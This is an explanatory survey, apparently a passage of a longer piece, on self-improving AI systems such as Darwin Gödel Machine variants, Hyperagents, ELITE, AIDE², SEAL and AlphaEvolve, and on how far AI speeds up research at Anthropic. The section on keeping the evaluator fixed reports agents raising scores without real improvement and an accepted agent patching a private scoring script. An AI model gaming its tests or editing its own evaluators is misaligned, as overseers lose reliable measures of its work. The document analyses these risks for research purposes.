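In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions o1 follows to diagnose a failure, and the agent can't change them. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving itself, since both involve editing code. This assumption fails for other skills, such as writing poetry, where improvement doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

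*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. The initial meta agent receives only the locations of the code and earlier results, and the number of rounds left.

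On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they did far better outside coding. Their median score for predicting paper decisions rose from 0 to 0.71, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. When people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for each new kind of task, it reached 0.59, and the difference between that and 0.71 wasn't statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore roughly matched the customised version without needing people to customise them.

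The evolved meta agents had added records of their own progress. According to a note from one run, version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and version 64 was more balanced. After version 66 accepted 94% of papers, the meta agent recorded that the previous change had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

The Mendel Gödel Machine changes the evidence that the agent gets before an edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) starts from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier variant that chooses parents by the success of all their descendants instead of by their own scores. Both the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the original Darwin Gödel Machine normally base an edit on one failed task. The Mendel version can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at the same task by two agents from different lineages. In the second case, the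 failing agent reads how the other approached the task and adapts the idea to its own code instead of copying the other's code.

Comparing failures should help an editor find the faulty part of a harness. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts, one of which is faulty. An editor that guesses has a one in five chance of picking the faulty part. Suppose the agent also failed a second task, which depends on two of those five parts and three others. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in one of the two shared parts, and the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model in which the comparisons are never misleading. Real failures often have unrelated causes, so the proof explains the design but doesn't show that it works.

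The experiments are more persuasive. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, starting from the same agent with the same budget of 200 task attempts, reached 77.9%. On two benchmarks not used during evolution, the Mendel harness scored 10 and 13 points higher than the starting harness, while the Huxley harness gained almost nothing.

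Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs, however. Without the comparisons across lineages, their system scored 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it still had one of the two new kinds of evidence. That gap is only two tasks out of about 60, so differences this small mean little. The full system's 15-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

### Choosing edits by reading them

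Testing takes the most resources in all these loops. ELITE, a method from Ren, Rong and colleagues, chooses edits without running new agents on tasks. In each generation, the model studies the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It implements each one in a separate copy of that agent, reads the resulting programs, and judges which changes work together, which overlap or conflict, and which are incomplete or needlessly complicated. It then writes one new agent that combines the compatible changes.

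In one generation, for example, one copy could read a command's complete output, and another reported the command's exit code, which shows whether it failed. ELITE put both improvements into the next agent, whereas choosing the better copy would have lost one of them.

The only automatic checks are fixed scripts that test whether the program works at all. They check that it compiles and has its required parts and, for the combined agent, that it can call its tools and get through its main steps. If the combined agent fails these checks, the parent stays in place.

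With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines scored slightly higher, at 86.7% and 88.3%, but they had used about 800 attempts per run at those same 60 tasks to choose their agents. ELITE used no such attempts and finished in about 5 hours, compared with 43 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 16 for the Huxley Gödel Machine.

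Scores on other benchmarks make the comparison more favourable to ELITE:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two machines that selected by score gained 27 and 28 points on the tasks used for selection and practically nothing elsewhere. In 2025, by contrast, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. Perhaps the 2025 run fixed clumsy file editing, an improvement that helps with any coding task but that a stronger base model needs less. The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

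In a more controlled comparison, Ren, Rong and colleagues kept ELITE's seven separate copies but, without combining them, chose the one that scored best on 30 of the Pro tasks. The score on Pro rose to 91.7%, while the scores on the other two benchmarks fell to 70% and 62%. This was a single run, but it is also consistent with the view that selecting an agent by its score on a benchmark partly tailors the agent to that benchmark.

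### Testing whether the improved agent is a better improver

To test whether a system has become better at improving itself, researchers have to give an old and a new version of the improver the same agent to work on and compare how much each improves it. A rising score isn't enough evidence, because a fixed procedure that proposed random edits and kept the useful ones would also raise the score for a while.

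The 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine paper compares the full system, in which improved agents do the editing, with a version in which the first agent makes every edit, however good its descendants have become. The full system reached 50% on SWE-bench and 38% on the Polyglot sample, against 39% and 28% for the other version. About 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the first agent made every edit.

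That is fair evidence that better coding agents are also better at editing coding agents. Still, the version whose editor didn't improve gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The full system also cost more than twice as much to run ($22,000 against about $10,000), so the two versions didn't have equal resources.

Hyperagents allow a cleaner test, because the improver is a separate part that researchers can move. Zhang and colleagues first let hyperagents evolve on judging papers and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then moved them to a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. For 50 rounds, the meta agent could edit the task agent but not itself. The gain in the test score over those 50 rounds measures how good the meta agent is at improving another program:

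| Task agent at the start | Meta agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. It had no previous exposure to mathematics grading, so it must have learned something general about improving programs, probably to keep records and compare versions. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine showed no gain when transferred in the same way.

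This is the best evidence from any of these projects that a system improved its own ability to improve. But the original meta agent is a very weak baseline. The task agents again started at zero because their answers were in the wrong format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 rounds. Some of the 0.62 therefore reflects the ability to solve a basic formatting problem.

The advantage also didn't last. In a longer experiment, the meta agents could also edit themselves, and each system ran for 200 rounds. Systems that began with evolved hyperagents produced a good grader sooner, but their final score of 0.64 wasn't significantly different from the 0.61 reached by systems that began from scratch. If each improvement made the next one easier, the early lead should have grown. It may have shrunk because there was little room left to improve, since a grader designed by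 people scored 0.67 on the same test.

AIDE² was tested in a harder way, against a strong baseline. Weco, an AI company, announced it in July 2026, and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. It works on research agents, which are given a program and a measure of its quality and try to raise the program's score within a fixed budget. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, runs the new version on a set of AI research tasks and keeps it if its average result beats the best so far.

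In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version spread its attempts over five strategies, whereas the first kept refining its best solution. It also summarised its history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. The final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run, including one on weather forecasting.

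In that run, though, the outer agent was the engineers' own agent throughout, not the improved one, and it ran on a stronger base model than the inner agent. The main result is therefore that one AI agent can improve another as well as people can. This isn't yet recursive self-improvement by the definition used here, although Srikanth and colleagues call it that because each rewrite builds on the last accepted one.

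Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They made the best inner agent from the first half of the run the outer agent, and compared it with the engineers' agent in that role. Each outer agent had three runs of 50 rounds, all starting with the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. Runs with the improved agent got near their final level after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because there were few runs and they varied a lot.

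The improved agent did as well as one that had taken people two years to develop, which is a respectable result but shows no sign of acceleration. Both averages ended almost exactly where the eight-day run did, at 0.778, so these tasks may leave little room for improvement above that level and be unable to separate two good improvers. More runs would help, but Srikanth and colleagues say they would be prohibitively expensive.

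The timing of the gains doesn't suggest acceleration either. In AIDE²'s main run, the loop accepted two rewrites in the first six rounds and five in the next 79. In one ELITE run, the first accepted agent raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. These systems seem to fix the easy faults first. An improver could still be getting better despite this pattern, if the remaining faults were getting harder to fix faster than it was improving.

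### Why the evaluator should stay fixed and outside the agent

Some self-editing agents have raised their scores without getting better at their tasks, much as Eurisko's H59 did. When a program selects agents by score, it keeps such an agent, and the agent's descendants inherit the trick. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have fewer ways to do this because they can rewrite their tools and prompts but not the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The main Hyperagents experiments keep the same parts fixed.

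The evaluator also has to stay the same for scores to be comparable over time. If an agent scores 40% in round 10 and 60% in round 50, but the tasks changed in between, the higher score may only reflect easier tasks.

In practice, the separation is rarely perfect. The model that diagnosed failures for the Darwin Gödel Machine could read the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could have included answers in its suggestions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. In AIDE², the inner agent sees only a public score for its work, and the loop selects agents by results on private data. Yet one of the accepted agents contained a patch to a private scoring script, which had been failing a whole task whenever a single test case crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it meant that an edit to the agent could change how the scoring worked, including for the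 worse.

ELITE needs its fixed checks, even though it seems to do without an outside evaluator. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. In an early generation, one of the seven copies solved only 3.3% of the tasks, which shows that a model reading its own code can produce a very bad version of itself. The evidence that ELITE works comes entirely from tests of the finished agents on tasks that had played no part in the process.

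The University of Cambridge paper *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) points out that improvement on a fixed test slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. Researchers there and their collaborators let the evaluators evolve with the agents, so that the tests keep getting harder. This may keep agents improving for longer, but their scores no longer measure progress on a constant scale. Checking that later agents are really better would still require a separate, unchanging set of tasks that is never used to select agents.

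## SEAL and AlphaEvolve, which change a model through its training

The self-editing agents rewrote their harnesses but not their base models. A language model can also help improve a base model by contributing to its training. In SEAL, a model writes the examples for its own further training. AlphaEvolve uses Google's language model, Gemini, to propose changes to programs, and Google has used one of the resulting programs to train Gemini. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in both cases, so neither system has to work out which ones to edit.

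### The two loops in SEAL

A company may want a model to know what is in a new document without putting the document into every prompt. Fine-tuning the model on the document, which means continuing to train an already trained model on a small amount of new text, barely helps. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative based on how students often rewrite lecture material as notes before an exam. The researchers ask the model to list implications of a passage and then fine-tune it on the list. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and was the country's longest until 1957, one implication is that it held the record for 25 years.

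They call such a list a self-edit. Some self-edits also contain training settings. SEAL trains the model to write better ones, using one loop inside another. The inner loop tests a single self-edit:

1. The model, with weights θ, reads a passage C and writes a self-edit SE.
2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on SE, which gives the copy new weights θ′.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the self-edit's score.

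The outer loop runs this test on several self-edits for each passage, keeps the best one, and fine-tunes the original model to write self-edits like it. It discards the copies. This process is meant to make the model better at writing study material, and it doesn't matter whether the model remembers the practice passages.

Each round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three fine-tuning runs per self-edit. Producing these 750 fine-tuned copies took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Zweiger and colleagues also tried more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, but found the training unstable.

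### Answering questions from memory

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and 200 new passages with 974 questions about them. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt.

| Fine-tuning data | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
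| Passage and the original model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications, after two rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL leads GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by only 0.7 points in the first column, or about seven questions, which is practically a tie. Its 4.4-point lead in the second column is more convincing.

A better prompt achieves much of the same gain. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the original model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing implications, accuracy was 49.4% without reinforcement learning. Asking for a "long list" of implications gave 49.3%. Both beat the 47.0% that SEAL reached after two rounds with the standard prompt. Two rounds of SEAL then raised accuracy to 55.6% with the rewriting prompt, but only to 51.8% with the long-list prompt, so the outer loop does teach the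 model something that these prompts don't.

SEAL meets the definition of recursive self-improvement in a limited way, since the model trained to write better self-edits also writes the candidates for the next round. With the standard prompt, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 43.7% after one round and 47.0% after two. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

### Choosing training settings for ARC puzzles

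The other experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For its self-edit, the model chose how to produce extra training examples from a puzzle's example pairs (by rotating or flipping the grids, for instance), how large the training steps should be, and how many times to go through the data. A program then fine-tuned a copy of the model with these choices and tested it on the puzzle.

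Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was trained on 11 puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of the 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. Without training on the first 11 puzzles, only 20% did, and without any fine-tuning the model solved none of the puzzles.

These percentages don't measure how well SEAL would do on ARC as a whole, because Zweiger and colleagues picked puzzles that the small model could solve with well-chosen settings. A single configuration designed by people solved all eight, so the model may have learned little more than one good way to fill in the form.

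### Forgetting earlier passages

A model that keeps learning has to make many updates in a row. Zweiger and colleagues tested whether a model would retain what it had learned by giving it a series of passages, updating it after each one, and asking again about the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It has the same cause as the problem with the one-weight model, where a change that corrected one answer spoiled another. SEAL's reward depends only on the new passage, so nothing in the outer loop discourages forgetting.

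*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (May 2026) describes SCoL, whose reward has one term for what the model learns from a new text and another for what it forgets from earlier ones. The model also chooses which parts of its weights to update, and writes its choice as text. Unlike SEAL's outer loop, SCoL keeps the best update at each step, so the model chooses each new update with weights that earlier updates have already changed.

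Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, deal with the case where only a few old examples remain. Before the update, the model makes up new inputs based on those examples and records its answers. During training, a program checks whether a proposed change to the weights conflicts with those answers, and makes the change smaller if it does. For example, if the new data would raise a weight by 0.4 but this would disturb the recorded answers, the program might raise it by only 0.1. In tests on five language models, this method preserved more of the old behaviour than adding the same made-up examples to the training data. Within one family of models, it also worked better on larger models.

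### Learning during use

A model could in principle learn from every conversation, but the language models in wide use don't. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update their models centrally every few weeks or months.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count longer reasoning or tool calls as learning, because these usually leave no lasting change in the model. It also excludes conversations that a company only saves for a later training run, because they don't benefit the model in use.

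Some recent methods do change weights during use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates one existing matrix in each of a language model's standard building blocks while the model processes its input. Earlier methods of this kind often needed a specially designed network. Because ordinary models already have this matrix, developers can add the method without training a new model from scratch. TTT-E2E, which *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes, also updates weights by predicting the next token, so that a model can store information from a long text in its weights. TTRL continues reinforcement learning on questions with no answer key, deriving the reward from the model's own sampled answers.

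When a model learns during use, its weights are no longer the ones its developers tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this as the main drawback of such learning, ahead of computing time. After a model's release, people benchmark it, try to make it misbehave, and test the software built around it, but their results apply to one set of weights. If a mail assistant changed its weights after each message, every user would soon have a slightly different and untested model.

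### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaEvolve works on training from the other side, by improving the programs that carry it out. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as a coding agent for any problem whose solutions a computer can score. A person supplies a starting program, marks the sections that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Then the loop begins:

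1. A program picks a parent from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. Gemini proposes an edit to the parent. A fast version of the model supplies most of the ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
3. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it. It can start with easy tests, so that bad candidates don't use up time on the expensive ones.
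4. Promising programs go into the database.

This resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but AlphaEvolve edits whatever program the user gives it, not its own harness. A small exception is that Gemini can suggest instructions for its own prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database.

Google gave AlphaEvolve, among other programs, part of a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a low-level routine that a chip runs over and over, and this one multiplies matrices. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles. Tiles that are too large don't fit either, and tiles that are too small make the chip spend too much time moving data. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices and details of the chip, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

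AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by its running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, evolved the rule on half of them and tested it on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The new rule could hardly break the kernel, since it only changes how the kernel divides up the multiplication.

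The search took days. Novikov and colleagues say engineers would have needed several months for the same work, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

### Why a 23% speedup saved only 1%

The kernel accounts for only a small part of training. Let f be the fraction of training time that it took before the change. If it now runs 1.23 times as fast, the fraction of the total time saved is

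f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.187f

A saving of 0.01 means f is about 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of training time. In a 1,000-hour training run, the kernel would have taken about 53 hours. It now takes about 43, and the other 947 hours are unchanged.

This is only an estimate. Novikov told VentureBeat that the kernel's "practical running time" had improved by 23%. If he meant that the running time fell by 23%, the kernel's share was about 4.3%. The 1% is also rounded, and a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between about 3% and 8%.

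Even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than the 53 hours it used to take. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Each further speedup of the same size also saves less time. Another speedup of 1.23 times would cut the kernel from 43 hours to 35, saving about 8 hours, compared with 10 the first time. To make training much faster, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many parts of it.

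### Whether AlphaEvolve improves itself

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has sped up Gemini's training, which creates a loop. Experiments support one part of this loop, that a better Gemini should make a better AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve gets better results with stronger language models, and on one mathematical problem it did worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a single small model.

The other half of the loop is weak, because faster training doesn't in itself make Gemini more capable. Google gets the same model 1% sooner, or can train for slightly longer in the same time, and nobody has shown that this made a later Gemini better at finding the next speedup. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each turn of the loop takes months. To make the connection more direct, they suggest training the next base model to produce by itself the kind of results that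 the current one reaches only with AlphaEvolve's search, though this was still a proposal in 2025.

Most of AlphaEvolve's other early results made computing more efficient. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle on machines that had run out of either memory or processor time. It also achieved a 32% speedup in a routine used to run finished models. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, but Google's ordinary design software found the same improvement at a later stage.

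Google has since made more use of AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, which will include an unusual circuit that the system proposed. The system also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

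Other companies report much larger training speedups in the same update. Schrödinger, which simulates molecules for drug discovery, made the training of its models of atomic forces roughly four times as fast. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna's search took three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidate programs. Klarna's gain may be much larger than Gemini's because AlphaEvolve could redesign much of the training program, whereas the Gemini result came from one rule in a kernel that experts had already tuned. Both sources come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve.

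### What SEAL and AlphaEvolve leave fixed

| | SEAL | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | Programs, some of which help to train later models |
| What proposes the change | The model itself, through training data and settings | Gemini, through edits to code |
| Evaluator | Questions or puzzles with known answers | A scoring function that people write |
| What stays fixed | The update method, the prompt template and the evaluator | Gemini's weights during the search, the unmarked code and the scoring function |

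Researchers could let the model change more of what SEAL leaves fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the harness. The study only lets the model write its own prompt templates and keeps the same method for turning training data into new weights.

Evaluation is harder to hand over to the model. SEAL can practise only on passages that come with questions and correct answers, and evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would remove the need for ready-made answers, but a model that misread the passage could write wrong answers and then be rewarded for matching them.

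AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate, so it can't be used on problems that require experiments by hand. Writing the scoring function can also be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that the experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions. Many of these constraints and rewards became clear only after the experts had seen early results.

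### Training on a model's own output

Researchers are interested in self-generated data partly because of a shortage of human text. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that the leading models will have used all publicly available human text by 2028. But a model that trains on its own output without an outside check can get worse.

When a model trains on its own output, its mistakes can build up. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an overview in Chinese, describes R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. The setter gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, so the problems get harder as the solver improves. No person supplies the answers. With a small Qwen model, the method first raised scores by about 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. After a few rounds, however, the answers that R-Zero treated as correct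 became less reliable, and the scores fell. Absolute Zero, a similar system, partly avoids this problem by running code to check its answers.

Output can also lose variety, even if none of it is wrong. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 of a model's training text uses a rare word, and the model reproduces that frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, the chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences could not learn the word, and neither could any later model in the line. If the word survives, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next generation. Repeated losses of this kind, together with accumulated errors, are known as model collapse.

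Training on self-generated data isn't always harmful. In the SEAL experiment, training the original model on implications it had written raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 39.7%, although nobody had filtered them. The facts came from a human-written passage, and each model went through only one update. The danger comes from many rounds of training in which each model learns only from the previous model's output.

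Filtering a model's output before training on it helps more with errors than with variety. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers and trains it only on the attempts that reach the right answer. This removes most of the wrong answers, but it can't bring back a rare word that the model has stopped using. To do that, developers have to keep some of the original human text in the training data.

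## How far AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and much of the increase probably came from AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached this estimate after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

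SEAL and AlphaEvolve each improve one part of training. A company that develops language models works on every part at once, so the system that improves is the whole laboratory, including its people, models and computers. People and copies of Claude write code, run experiments and train the next Claude, which then joins in the work. Claude's weights don't change while it works, and ordinary training sets its successor's weights. Which changes are kept depends on test results and people's judgement.

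A laboratory can also speed up its research by hiring more researchers or buying more chips, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Most of the published figures measure something narrower than the speed of research.

### Claude's share of the code

According to Anthropic, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is cautious because it leaves out scripts and experimental code, and because some of the lines not credited to Claude come from other automatic tools.

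The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. If an agent writes 400 lines for a job that an engineer would have done in 100, the count quadruples for the same work. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent that long on them, so they didn't speed up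 development of the next model by four years.

Staff estimates may also be too high. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic used in a February risk report. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

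Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. METR compared how long experienced programmers took over tasks with and without AI tools, using data from February to June 2025, and found that the tools made them 20% slower. In August 2025 it began a larger study with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those are probably the people it helps most. Some of those who did take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

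### Faster training code and an open research problem

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

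This is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of task, because the starting code and the checks stayed the same. It doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. The speedup depends on how slow the starting code is, and engineers have already tuned the code that trains large models. When AlphaEvolve improved a part of Gemini's training that experts had worked on, it saved 1% of the training time.

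In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude more freedom, setting a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest useful score was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the highest was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week. The agents closed 97%, proposing and running all the experiments themselves.

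The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, though, about ten times as long as two people work in an ordinary week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment shows that agents can do a complete piece of research when a score measures their progress, but many research problems don't have such a score.

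### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make decisions in research that has no score. It took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. This judge rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview better 64% of the time.

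These were all moments when the person had chosen badly, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of what an overall comparison would look like. Let p be the share of moments at which the researcher chooses badly, and suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest. It then wins more than half of all comparisons only if

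0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5

which means that p has to be above about 0.68. Claude's choices would be better on the whole only if researchers went wrong about two times in three.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, either. The judge could see that the researcher's idea had failed, but the model's idea might have failed too. The rise from 51% to 64% between models is more informative than either number alone, because every model was tested on the same moments.

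### Why faster tasks don't make research equally fast

Suppose a research project takes ten days: four to write the code, four to wait for training runs, and two to choose experiments and interpret the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the project takes six and a half days, so research becomes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take six days. Amdahl's law applies here, as it did to AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

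Researchers can use the time they save to start other projects, but those compete for the same computers. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue. Code review has also become a bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

Making experiments faster to implement can still change which ones people run. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the team used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and now tries far more of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping. To find out whether the experiments produce anything useful, one has to look at the resulting models.

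### METR's estimate

METR therefore measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, but according to Brinsa they neither asked for nor received access to test those models.

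The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. dprkay's Shortform (2026), an outside look at METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the earlier period.

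| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Different assumptions about difficulty give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

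Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. In dprkay's version, which fits METR's chart quite well, scores jump when Anthropic introduces its larger Mythos models and then climb 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from building a bigger model wouldn't repeat every few months, whereas a steeper slope would keep adding to the lead. A jump alone is less likely, however. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models by themselves could be read as one jump with no change in slope, but that Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that reading.

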